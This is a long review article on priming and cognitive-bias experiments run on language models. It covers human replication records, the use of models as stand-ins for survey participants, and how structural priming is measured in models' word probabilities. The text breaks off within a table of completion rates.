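# Priming and cognitive-bias experiments on language models, and whether their results hold in real use

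## What these experiments are and where they come from

Priming and cognitive-bias experiments on language models are psychological tests that researchers first gave to people and now give to AI systems that produce text. In a typical test, researchers ask the same question twice with one detail changed and check whether the answer changes. They might add an irrelevant number before the question or replace "lives saved" with "lives lost". Psychologists, linguists and pollsters developed many such tests during the twentieth century. Since about 2019, researchers have used them on language models, some to learn how the models process language and others to find out how reliable their judgement is. Critics object that the tasks hardly resemble what people use the models for.

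### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The nurse telephoned the", a model may give "doctor" a fairly high probability and "volcano" a tiny one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on these systems, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this probability as P(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is all the tokens before it.

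"All the tokens before it" covers the user's question, anything the user pasted above it, and the part of the answer already written. No rule excludes irrelevant text, so any earlier sentence can shift the probabilities of later words, at least slightly. Showing only that an earlier sentence changed a model's output therefore provides very little information. The experiment becomes informative when the researcher predicts the direction of the change and a similar sentence without the feature thought to cause the change does not produce it.

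Researchers with access to the probabilities can read them directly. Otherwise they have to collect answers. Software usually draws each word at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Software can also take the most likely word every time, which is called greedy decoding, and then the same prompt (the text given to the model) yields the same answer on each run. The choice affects what an experiment can detect. If an irrelevant number raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.75, researchers can see the shift in the probabilities or, with some noise, in a few hundred sampled answers. They can't see it with greedy decoding, because the answer is "yes" in both cases.

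Developers usually train language models in two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and web pages. A model with only this training is called a base model. In the second, developers train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The result is called a post-trained model, or an "instruct" or "chat" model. Most models the public uses are post-trained, and most testing concentrates on them. Testing base models as well can help to locate the origin of a bias. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, list three proposed origins: human errors preserved in the training text, features of the network's design that make the order of the text matter, and post-training on ratings from people who have biases of their own. If a bias appears in a post-trained model but not in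 its base model, post-training becomes the more likely origin.

### Priming, cognitive bias and response bias

Priming occurs when something a person met earlier (the prime) affects how they process or answer a later item (the target). The psychologist Kathryn Bock demonstrated this with sentence structure in a classic experiment in the 1980s. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* recounts that she disguised the experiment as a memory test. Participants repeated sentences aloud, some active ("One of the fans punched the referee") and some passive ("The referee was punched by one of the fans"), and then described pictures of unrelated events. According to the summary in *Investigating syntactic priming cumulative effects in MT-human interaction*, people who had just spoken a passive sentence tended to describe the next picture with another passive. Linguists call this structural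 priming. Both forms are correct English, and to show priming an experimenter needs to show only that the prime influenced the response, whether or not the response was correct.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a standard of correct or consistent reasoning, and anyone who reports one has to state the standard. Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) contains the best-known example, the "Asian disease" problem. Students chose between two programmes against an outbreak that threatened 600 lives. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400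 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

One third of 600 is 200, so the gamble and the certain option have the same expected result in both versions, and preferring either is defensible. But the answers are inconsistent, because a preference should not reverse when only the description of the outcomes changes. Psychologists call such a reversal a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option, and losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

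Response bias is a regular shift in survey answers caused by the wording, format or order of a question. In a 1941 study by Rugg, 62% of respondents answered "no" when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it are the same in practice, but the two figures differ by 16 percentage points. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested this result, among others, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They also describe a case in which the answer options affected the responses. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the top category on the scale than when the scale started at two and a half hours.

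These categories overlap. Hyman and Sheatsley found in 1950 that Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to their country if they had first answered a question about American reporters in communist countries. A pollster would call this question-order effect a response bias, and a psychologist could equally call the first question a prime. The label matters when someone calls the result an error, because only a researcher who uses the term "cognitive bias" is committed to saying that the answers violate a standard.

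### Matched pairs and random assignment

The disease problem and Rugg's question have the same design. The researcher writes two versions of an item that differ only in the feature under test, so that a reliable difference in the answers must come from that feature. Two prompts written this way for a language model are a matched pair. Changing only one feature is hard. Rugg's two versions also differ in which answer an opponent of the speeches has to give, "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so a general habit of answering "no" would produce the same gap as a reluctance to endorse the harsh word "forbid".

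In experiments on people, memory can also distort the results. Someone who has just chosen to save 200 lives for certain may recognise the second version of the problem and give a matching answer just to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave the two versions to separate groups. A gap between the groups' answers could still reflect who happened to be in each group. Random assignment addresses this because the groups then differ only by chance, and a statistical test can estimate how large a gap chance would plausibly produce.

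This part is easier with a language model, because the researcher can give the same model both versions in separate, fresh contexts and compare the results directly. If the researcher samples 150 answers to one prompt, they all come from one model's probabilities for that prompt, so they are not equivalent to answers from 150 respondents. More samples make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but the researcher needs many matched pairs to find out whether the effect would persist with a different disease, a different number or slightly different wording.

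### Which human findings are secure

Several of the psychological results that researchers might try on a model have proved unreliable in people. In 2014, Klein and colleagues tested 13 published effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, using the same computer-based procedure everywhere, in a project known as Many Labs. The table shows the effects closest to the subject of this report. Effect sizes are in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

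| Effect | Original d | Pooled d in the replication | Samples with a significant effect in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| "Allow" against "forbid" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Disease framing | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Television answer scale | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Order of the reporter questions | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |
| American flag shifts political views | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
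| Picture of money raises support for the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number seen earlier. The four anchoring questions were about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Anchoring appeared in every sample. The original figure comes from a different design, so the apparent growth of the effect means little. The disease-framing effect was about half its original size but is still solid. The question-order effect is so small that a sample of a hundred people could easily fail to show it, but the pooled data leave little doubt that it exists. Klein and colleagues found that nearly all the systematic variation in their results depended on which effect they were testing, and almost none on the sample.

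The two failures at the bottom of the table are cases of social priming, the idea that an incidental cue can change attitudes or behaviour not directly connected with it. In the most famous example, Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that people walked away more slowly after working with words related to old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the effect as d = 1.04 in the first experiment and 0.79 in a repeat in the same 1996 article, which is very large for so slight a cue. Doyen and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in 2012.

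Other social-priming findings have also failed to replicate. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Of the 18 attempts that included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was d = 0.002. However, a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, which pooled the wider literature and corrected for publication bias, concluded that the effect is real. Others argue that priming depends on delicate circumstances that replicators fail to recreate. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that statistical corrections cannot fully repair a biased literature, and that some hidden condition would have to have cancelled the effect in all 52 independent attempts. Their reply is persuasive, and at the least, social-priming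 results are not established well enough to serve as a human baseline for language models.

Semantic priming is a different effect, despite the shared name. People recognize a word faster after a related one, so they identify "cat" faster after "dog" than after "bus". *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect in pooled data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. It was small, at 0.12 of a standard deviation in response time; an earlier English-language project had put the gain at around 25 milliseconds. Although the average effect is well established, it is a poor way to rank individuals. When Buchanan and colleagues split each person's trials in half and compared the two halves, the reliability was only 0.08, so a person who showed strong priming in one half was hardly more likely than anyone else to show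 it in the other.

Structural priming also has a good record. *TelePriming sentence production in aphasia* describes it as occurring across many sentence structures and languages, in speech and writing, and in young children and older adults. The effect is stronger when the prime and the target share a verb, which gives researchers a more specific pattern to look for in a model than repetition alone.

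Outside these well-studied effects, a finding's reputation is a weak guide to whether it will replicate. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a second large project, retested 28 published findings and obtained a significant result in the original direction for 15.

How much the replication record in humans matters depends on the claim being made about the model. A researcher who says that a model is biased in the way people are needs the human effect to be real. If a model wrote that a character walked slowly after a passage full of words about old age, the output might reflect associations in its training text, or the fame of the 1996 study, but it would not resemble any behaviour that independent laboratories have found in people. A researcher who asks only whether a model answers equivalent questions consistently can do without human data.

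### How the tests reached language models

The idea of giving psychological tests to machines is older than language models. Ye and colleagues trace it to a 1964 program by Evans that could solve parts of intelligence tests, and to an early-2000s proposal for "psychometric AI", whose supporters wanted a system that could excel at every established test of mental ability. Those programs had to be built for their tests, but a language model can take any test that fits into text, so researchers could use a century of psychological material with little extra work.

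Linguists were early users of these experiments. From around 2019 they ran priming experiments on the smaller models of the time to see how a prime changed the probabilities of later words. Work on judgement and decision-making followed as models became able to answer questions in ordinary prose. The framing studies that Song and colleagues cite include one by Jones and Steinhardt from 2022. In 2023 Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a set of classic tasks, many of them vignettes (short written scenarios that end in a question). According to Ye and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 performed about as well as people and also showed framing and anchoring effects.

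In the same year, Hagendorff proposed the name "machine psychology" for this kind of work. Hagendorff and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made fewer of the quick intuitive errors that such tasks tend to elicit than less advanced models did, although some biases persisted. Researchers soon disagreed about whether progress in general removes biases. Ye and colleagues cite later work in which larger models without deliberate countermeasures showed stronger biases. They also describe a continuing disagreement over whether tests designed for humans measure a meaningful pattern in a model or only its skill at imitating text.

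## Deciding what the test is for, and the objection that laboratory tasks are far from use

Researchers can give a model a well-designed psychological test and still learn little about how it will behave in real use. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, writing that studies of linguistic priming and cognitive biases use settings "often removed from actual downstream use cases", meaning the jobs people eventually give a model. Such studies therefore offer limited guidance on when a model can stand in for people.

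The strength of the objection depends on the test's purpose. A researcher may want to learn what a model represents, to use it in place of human respondents or experimental subjects, or to predict the errors of a deployed system. The three works that Tjuatja and colleagues cited as examples mostly serve the first purpose.

### Learning what a model represents

One of the three, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), examines how an argument's content affects judgements of its validity. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes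 that some students are professors. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged validity more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, studied words that make no sense in context. In one item, Mike loses control of his mountain bike, hits a tree, and is lucky to have been wearing his "helmet", "dirt" or "table". The last two are equally absurd, but recordings of brain activity had shown that people process "dirt" more easily, apparently because it is related to mountain biking. Michaelov and Bergen ran the items from three such experiments through eight models, which almost always gave the related word a higher probability than the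 unrelated one.

The third work, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues' *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), tested whether a sentence about a teacher cooking a chicken for a worker raises the probability a model assigns to the same construction in a sentence about a guest throwing a pot to a lady. The models generally showed this effect, called structural priming. Because the two sentences share a structure but not content words, Sinclair and colleagues took this as evidence that the models represent structure to some degree separately from the words.

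None of these studies set out to decide whether a model could answer a survey. Michaelov and Bergen's question was partly about the human mind. Some psychologists think that a separate associative mechanism is needed to explain why "dirt" is easier than "table", while others think that prediction is enough. The models they tested learned only to predict words, so finding the effect there shows that prediction alone can produce it. (Whether prediction does produce it in people is a further question.)

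For this kind of work, distance from ordinary use hardly matters and can even help. Michaelov and Bergen discuss an earlier study that used natural text to compare models with brain recordings. They grant that natural text is closer to real reading, but it did not let the researchers isolate the effect of relatedness, because in ordinary prose a word related to the topic usually also makes sense in the sentence. Separating relatedness from sense requires sentences that people wouldn't ordinarily write.

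The objection applies again when a researcher moves from claims about representation to claims about performance. Sinclair and colleagues say they are interested in structure partly because it is necessary for tasks that require language understanding. They may well be right, but a priming score doesn't show how well a model will do on such a task.

### Using a model as a human stand-in

To use a model as a stand-in for human participants, a researcher typically describes a person to it (age, gender, education), presents the experiment and asks how that person would respond. This costs far less than recruiting people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers justify the substitution. Researchers usually check the model against human data in one setting, then rely on it in a related setting where they have no human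 data. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement in the first setting doesn't justify using the model in place of people in the second.

Memorisation is part of the problem. If the scenarios used to compare a model with people were in its training text, its agreement with people on them will overstate its agreement on other scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which used novel scenarios.

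The other part is statistical, and would remain even if a model's answers were close to people's on average. Suppose a researcher asks whether supporters of one party donate more than supporters of another. If the model slightly overestimates donations for one party and slightly underestimates them for the other, the errors cancel in the overall average but distort the difference between the parties. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

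The largest comparison in their review covers 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The two figures may come from different models, and a non-significant human result doesn't prove that an effect is absent. Still, if a model produces significant results in almost every experiment, those results are poor evidence that any particular effect exists.

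Models can also stand in for people in more modest ways. A researcher can collect some human answers, use them to estimate the model's errors, and correct a larger set of model answers accordingly, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes using models only to pilot an experiment. Researchers read the models' reasoning to see whether different demographic groups might interpret a question differently, and people then answer the final version. Mistakes do less harm at that stage, although models may disagree there too. *UnexpectedParrots* also describes a simulation in which only one of the models tested reproduced the simple expectation that economists show a weaker framing effect than laypeople.

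Tjuatja and colleagues responded by testing models on survey wording, where there are concrete proposals to replace human respondents with models. They found that the models generally did not shift their answers as people do.

### The rewording experiment

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that human-like answers to one set of inputs give no reason to expect human-like answers when someone rewords them. A system trained on text can be expected to handle new text that resembles its training data, but two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean very different things. A model that stands in for human participants has to handle new inputs, since researchers have little reason to run an experiment whose answers they already know.

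Schröder and colleagues tested the argument on a well-known success. Dillion and colleagues had reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Schröder's team took 30 of these scenarios and wrote a second version of each, with similar wording but a different meaning. In one, a man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". In another, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones.

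They randomly assigned people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and kept 374 participants after an attention check. They gave four models the same instructions and some example ratings, and repeated each query ten times. One model was Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments.

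| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Correlation between the rater's own original and reworded ratings | Average shift after rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

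On the original items, all four models' ratings matched people's almost perfectly. The match was much weaker on the reworded items, mainly because the rewording changed people's ratings far more than the models'. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. For the prisoners' campaign, people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. Centaur's extra training on human responses made little difference, as its results were close to those of the Llama model it was built from.

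The experiment shows convincingly that a correlation of 0.99 can fail to carry over to similar-looking items, but it is less useful for estimating how often this happens. Schröder and colleagues wrote the new items to separate wording from meaning, and some are bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", though the instructions warned both people and models that strange items were not errors. Results also varied by model, with Llama and Centaur doing better than the two GPT models. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between original and reworded ratings for Llama and Centaur was not significantly higher than the human one, although a separate regression analysis still found that rewording affected these two models differently from people.

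All four models are now old, and their over-reliance on familiar wording may not be typical of later models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the opposite error. Changing a scenario about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. This is evidence against the idea that models generally ignore small changes in meaning, but it supports the conclusion that agreement between models and people on one version of a scenario is weak evidence that they will agree on the next.

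A model can also agree with people on one question about a scenario and disagree on another. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with existing human data on a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People rated the physician's moral character 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale when the physician reported the fraud, and the models broadly reproduced this preference. But reporting made no difference to people's ratings of how much the physician wanted to help others (−0.01 points), whereas it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A researcher who checked only the character ratings would have concluded that the models were good substitutes for people.

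Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four psychological tasks with an order to always output the letter J. On all four, Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did. It performed best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Because Centaur was trained to predict human choices rather than obey orders, ignoring the false instruction is not in itself a fault. But a good fit to human data can't establish that the model worked from the task as people understood it. Some of the fit may come from patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

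### Predicting the errors of a deployed system

An organisation that uses a model to review loan applications cares whether an irrelevant figure in the file can change the recommendation, but may not care whether the model resembles a person. An anchoring question about the height of Mount Everest is very different from a loan review, because the question is short, the irrelevant number is right beside it, and nothing depends on the answer.

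Researchers who study moral competence in models have made a similar criticism. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios, which may not assess what deployment requires. Yanik Guyot, Snoswell and Lazar object to "prepackaged" scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features, and to the lack of tests of whether a model notices that it needs more information. The same criticism applies to most cognitive-bias vignettes, because the writer has already selected the relevant facts, whereas a deployed system often has to select them itself.

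Human biases may also be the wrong errors to look for. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic reasoning tasks, ten times each, and separated the typical human mistake from other wrong answers. Other wrong answers were more common in every model. GPT-3.5 made the human mistake in 21.7% of its responses and gave some other wrong answer in 44.1%. Scoring only for human biases would have missed most of the errors. These models are now out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

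Laboratory tests may still predict errors in use, but researchers have to measure whether they do. The early evidence is discouraging. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports weak or negative correlations between models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality and their behaviour in applied tasks.

### The case for laboratory tasks

The main defence of these experiments is the research programme that Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) set out in *Machine Psychology*. Dasgupta and Lampinen, who led the reasoning study that Tjuatja and colleagues criticised, co-wrote the paper. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that an ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs, whereas a good psychological experiment can reveal how it arrives at its answers. The experimenter works out how a model with a certain capacity should behave differently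 from one without it, then adds controls to rule out other explanations for the behaviour. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because someone who makes a mistake in a calculation may still know arithmetic. These methods also work on commercial models whose developers do not disclose the internal workings.

This is a good defence of experiments on what models represent. Hagendorff and colleagues also expect that understanding the underlying process will help predict how a model will generalise and where it will fail. That is plausible, but researchers would still have to test each prediction in the new setting. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that many existing studies copy their prompts from published psychology, which the models have probably seen in training, or rely on a few hand-picked prompts. They recommend writing new items and varying the wording widely. Doing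 so would have exposed the failure that Schröder and colleagues found, but it would not justify replacing human participants with models on items that nobody has checked.

Another reply is that psychologists learned a lot about people from equally artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues describe the famous Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule, but people choose 3 much more often than 7. In one study, even academic mathematicians scored below 50%. When the rule is instead that people drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, many more participants correctly choose the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

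So we can learn about people from artificial tasks, but this example also supports the critics. Psychologists discovered how much content matters by comparing the abstract version with a realistic one. If they had used only the letters and numbers, they would have badly underestimated how well people check familiar rules.

The most useful reply to those worried about deployed systems is that a human bias can supply a hypothesis for an applied test. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) drew on the framing effect to hypothesise that code-writing models might rely on irrelevant information. They placed an unrelated function before a programming task and found that the models often copied from it. Tjuatja and colleagues contrast this study favourably with the three they criticise. Because the researchers look for the error directly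 in the applied task, the study doesn't depend on a laboratory score carrying over to real use. They can also consider how much harm the error would do. Jones and Steinhardt note that code that fails to compile is much less dangerous than code that deletes a user's files.

### What each purpose requires of a test

The choice of purpose settles most of the design, including whether the researcher needs human data at all.

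| Purpose | Human baseline | Correct answer | Realistic input | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what a model represents | Needed only for claims about similarity to people | Often unnecessary; the researcher needs a predicted direction and a control | Unnecessary; artificial items can help to isolate a cause | Change in word probabilities or answers between matched pairs |
| Using a model as a human stand-in | Essential, from the relevant population and on new items | Unnecessary; people's actual answers are the standard, including their mistakes | The survey or experiment itself, in several wordings | Direction and size of effects, spread of answers, and relations between measures |
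| Predicting errors of a deployed system | Optional; useful when the alternative is a human doing the job | Essential, or at least a rule that equivalent inputs should get equivalent outputs | Essential, including the length and clutter of real material | Frequency and cost of errors in the task |

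## Measuring priming in a model's word probabilities

Researchers can test a model for structural priming by measuring how one sentence changes the probability of the next. English is convenient for this because it often has two structures for the same content. For example, "The guest threw the pot to the lady" has a prepositional structure, with the recipient after "to", while "The guest threw the lady the pot" has a double-object structure and no preposition.

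### The Priming Effect

Sinclair and colleagues gave this test the form that several later studies adopted. They score the same target sentence twice, once after a prime with the same structure and once after a prime that has the same content but the other structure. The difference is the Priming Effect:

Priming Effect = log P(target | same-structure prime) − log P(target | other-structure prime)

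The log probability of the target given the prime is written log P(target | prime). To calculate it, the researcher puts the prime before the target and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the target's tokens.

Suppose a model gives the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" a log probability of −41.2 after the prime "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and −42.0 after "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" (both values are invented). The Priming Effect is −41.2 − (−42.0) = 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, the target is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely after the prime with the matching structure. Even then, its probability is only around 1 in 10^18, which is typical of the sentences that Sinclair and colleagues used.

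The measure compares one target after two primes, rather than two targets after one prime, because two targets would differ in more than their fit with the prime. If the double-object version scored higher after a prepositional prime, the model might give it a higher probability whatever comes before. Prasad and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019, when they trained a model briefly on sentences of one structure and measured how much its predictions improved for each structure. The improvement depended on how improbable the sentences had been to begin with, so they corrected for this statistically. Sinclair and colleagues found that the assumptions behind this correction did not hold in their own data. A single target makes the correction unnecessary, because the target's length and vocabulary affect both terms equally and cancel out.

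A double-object prime might still raise the probability of almost any sentence that follows it, so researchers need to test targets of both structures. Sinclair and colleagues count a positive effect for both as the clearest evidence of structural priming. If the effect is positive for one structure and negative for the other, one prime makes both kinds of target more likely than the other prime does. In the smallest version of DialoGPT, a model trained on dialogue, a passive prime raised the probability of active sentences more than an active prime did.

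### What strengthens and weakens the effect

For these tests, Sinclair and colleagues built PRIME-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million prime–target pairs generated from templates. It covers prepositional and double-object structures, and active and passive sentences. Each target usually appears with ten different primes, so that a single odd prime can't determine the result. In the core set, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs and contain no words that people associate with each other. They also use different articles, and where one prepositional sentence has "to", the other has "for".

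OpenAI's GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL both showed positive average effects for all four structures on the core set. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime gave a higher probability to 60.5% of active targets, 65.4% of prepositional ones, 72.1% of double-object ones and 81.0% of passive ones. Chance would give 50%, so the effect is real, but it does not appear in many individual pairs.

Sinclair and colleagues found that priming in GPT-2 Large was generally stronger when the prime and target had related meanings, and much stronger when they shared words. Repeating the verb strengthened priming more than repeating the nouns did. For active and double-object sentences, the largest boost came from repeating only function words (grammatical words such as "the", "to" and "was"), whereas experiments on people suggest that repeated function words do not drive structural priming.

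Placing three filler sentences, such as "you might come", between prime and target weakened priming. The effect remained fairly strong for active and passive sentences but dropped sharply for the other two structures. Each additional prime, up to five, increased the score. However, the comparison was always with a single prime of the other structure, so some of the increase may come from having more sentences in the same simple style before the target.

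Two further experiments test how abstract the representation is. In the first, the primes were grammatical but nonsensical sentences, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The priming effect became negative for active and prepositional targets and shrank for the others, whereas people show similar priming from nonsensical and sensible sentences. In the second, Sinclair and colleagues lengthened some noun phrases, so that "the tea" might become "the awful tea from Spain". The prime and target then had different sequences of word types, but the effect stayed positive, though often weaker. So GPT-2 Large seems to represent more than a fixed sequence of nouns and verbs, but its representation of structure depends more on meaning than people's does.

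### Where in the sentence the effect arises

A priming score summed over a whole sentence can be misleading. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, applied this measure to eight models, including post-trained ones. They found that when the effect for a prepositional target was high, the effect for its double-object counterpart tended to be low, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77. Only 26% to 38% of items showed priming in both directions.

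Part of the explanation is that whole-sentence scores include words that come before the two structures differ. The prepositional sentence "The baker gave the cake to the lady" and the double-object sentence "The baker gave the lady the cake" both begin with "The baker gave the". Suppose these four words are less probable after a prepositional prime than after a double-object prime, by 1.0 on the log scale. They then add −1.0 to the priming score for the prepositional target and +1.0 to the score for the double-object target. If the rest of each sentence adds a true priming effect of 0.5, the totals are −0.5 and 1.5. The prepositional sentence appears to resist priming, although the structure of the prime had the same effect on both sentences.

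Jumelet and colleagues therefore calculated the effect token by token and added a score that starts where the two structures diverge. For the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, this score weakened the correlation from −0.76 to −0.52. Some imbalance remained, so the shared opening words explained only part of it. Unlike humans, who usually show stronger priming for the prepositional structure, the models showed stronger priming for the double-object structure.

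The token scores also show which words the prime affects. At the first word that differs ("cake" or "lady"), the effect was still lopsided. It became consistent only at the next word, which is "to" in one sentence and "the" in the other. Sharing a preposition between prime and target was among the strongest predictors of priming. Much of the apparent structural priming in whole-sentence scores could therefore be a raised probability for one small word, but not all of it, because some priming survives in the core set, which removes the overlap. Jumelet and colleagues also cite studies that found priming between languages, where prime and target share few words.

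The inverse frequency effect, in which an unusual prime has more influence than an ordinary one, is also difficult to explain by copying. Jumelet and colleagues found it in models for sentences with a low overall probability and for verbs used in their less common structure. A leading explanation for the effect in people is that we learn from prediction errors, so a surprising sentence changes our expectations more. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, took the effect as a sign that errors also drive in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. But human writers show the effect too, so the training text contains it, and a model could reproduce it without learning from its errors as it reads. Jumelet and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by training models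 on text whose statistics the researchers control.

### Related words in sentences that make no sense

PRIME-LM's core set excludes associated words because they can raise a target's probability independently of structure. Michaelov and Bergen studied the influence of association directly with their pairs of equally absurd words, such as "dirt" and "table" in the mountain-bike story. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so lower surprisal means higher probability.

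Their three sets of sentences tested two kinds of relatedness. In two sets, the related word was connected to the word people would expect. For example, most people expect "car" after "The commuter drove to work in her", and the experiment compared "brakes" with "poetry". In the third set, the related word was connected to the event described. A story about visiting an art museum ended with someone waiting in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush".

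The related word had significantly lower surprisal in 23 of the 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets). The exception was Google's BERT on the set with the commuter, where there was no sign of a difference (p = 0.93). Michaelov and Bergen point out that BERT was the least powerful of the eight. BERT also learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, but here it had only the words before the gap. That handicap can't explain the exception by itself, because three other models learned in a similar way and showed the effect on every set. Since the only failure was in one old model, the general finding is secure, at least for English sentences of this kind.

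"Brakes" and "poetry" may differ in how common they are, which could affect a comparison of their probabilities. The single-target design avoids this problem. Most of Michaelov and Bergen's statistical analyses accounted for the baseline surprisal of each word and each sentence. The result also shows that a rise in probability is weak evidence of understanding, because a model can make "brakes" more likely even where the word makes no sense.

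### Scoring what the model writes

All these scores come from sentences that the researcher supplied. After a prime, a model might give a prepositional sentence twice the probability and still almost never write one. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested this by giving seven base models a prime, followed by an opening such as "The student sent the", and sampling a continuation.

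Pucci and colleagues used several baselines, including no prime, a prime with neither structure, and, in the strictest comparison, a prime with the other structure. They also distinguished unrelated primes from coherent ones, where the new sentence begins with a person from the prime ("gave a toy to a man. The man sent the"). The table gives averages across the seven models, calculated from their reported rates.

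| Text before the opening words | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated sentence with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Unrelated sentence with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Coherent sentence with the same structure | 33.3% | 21.2% |

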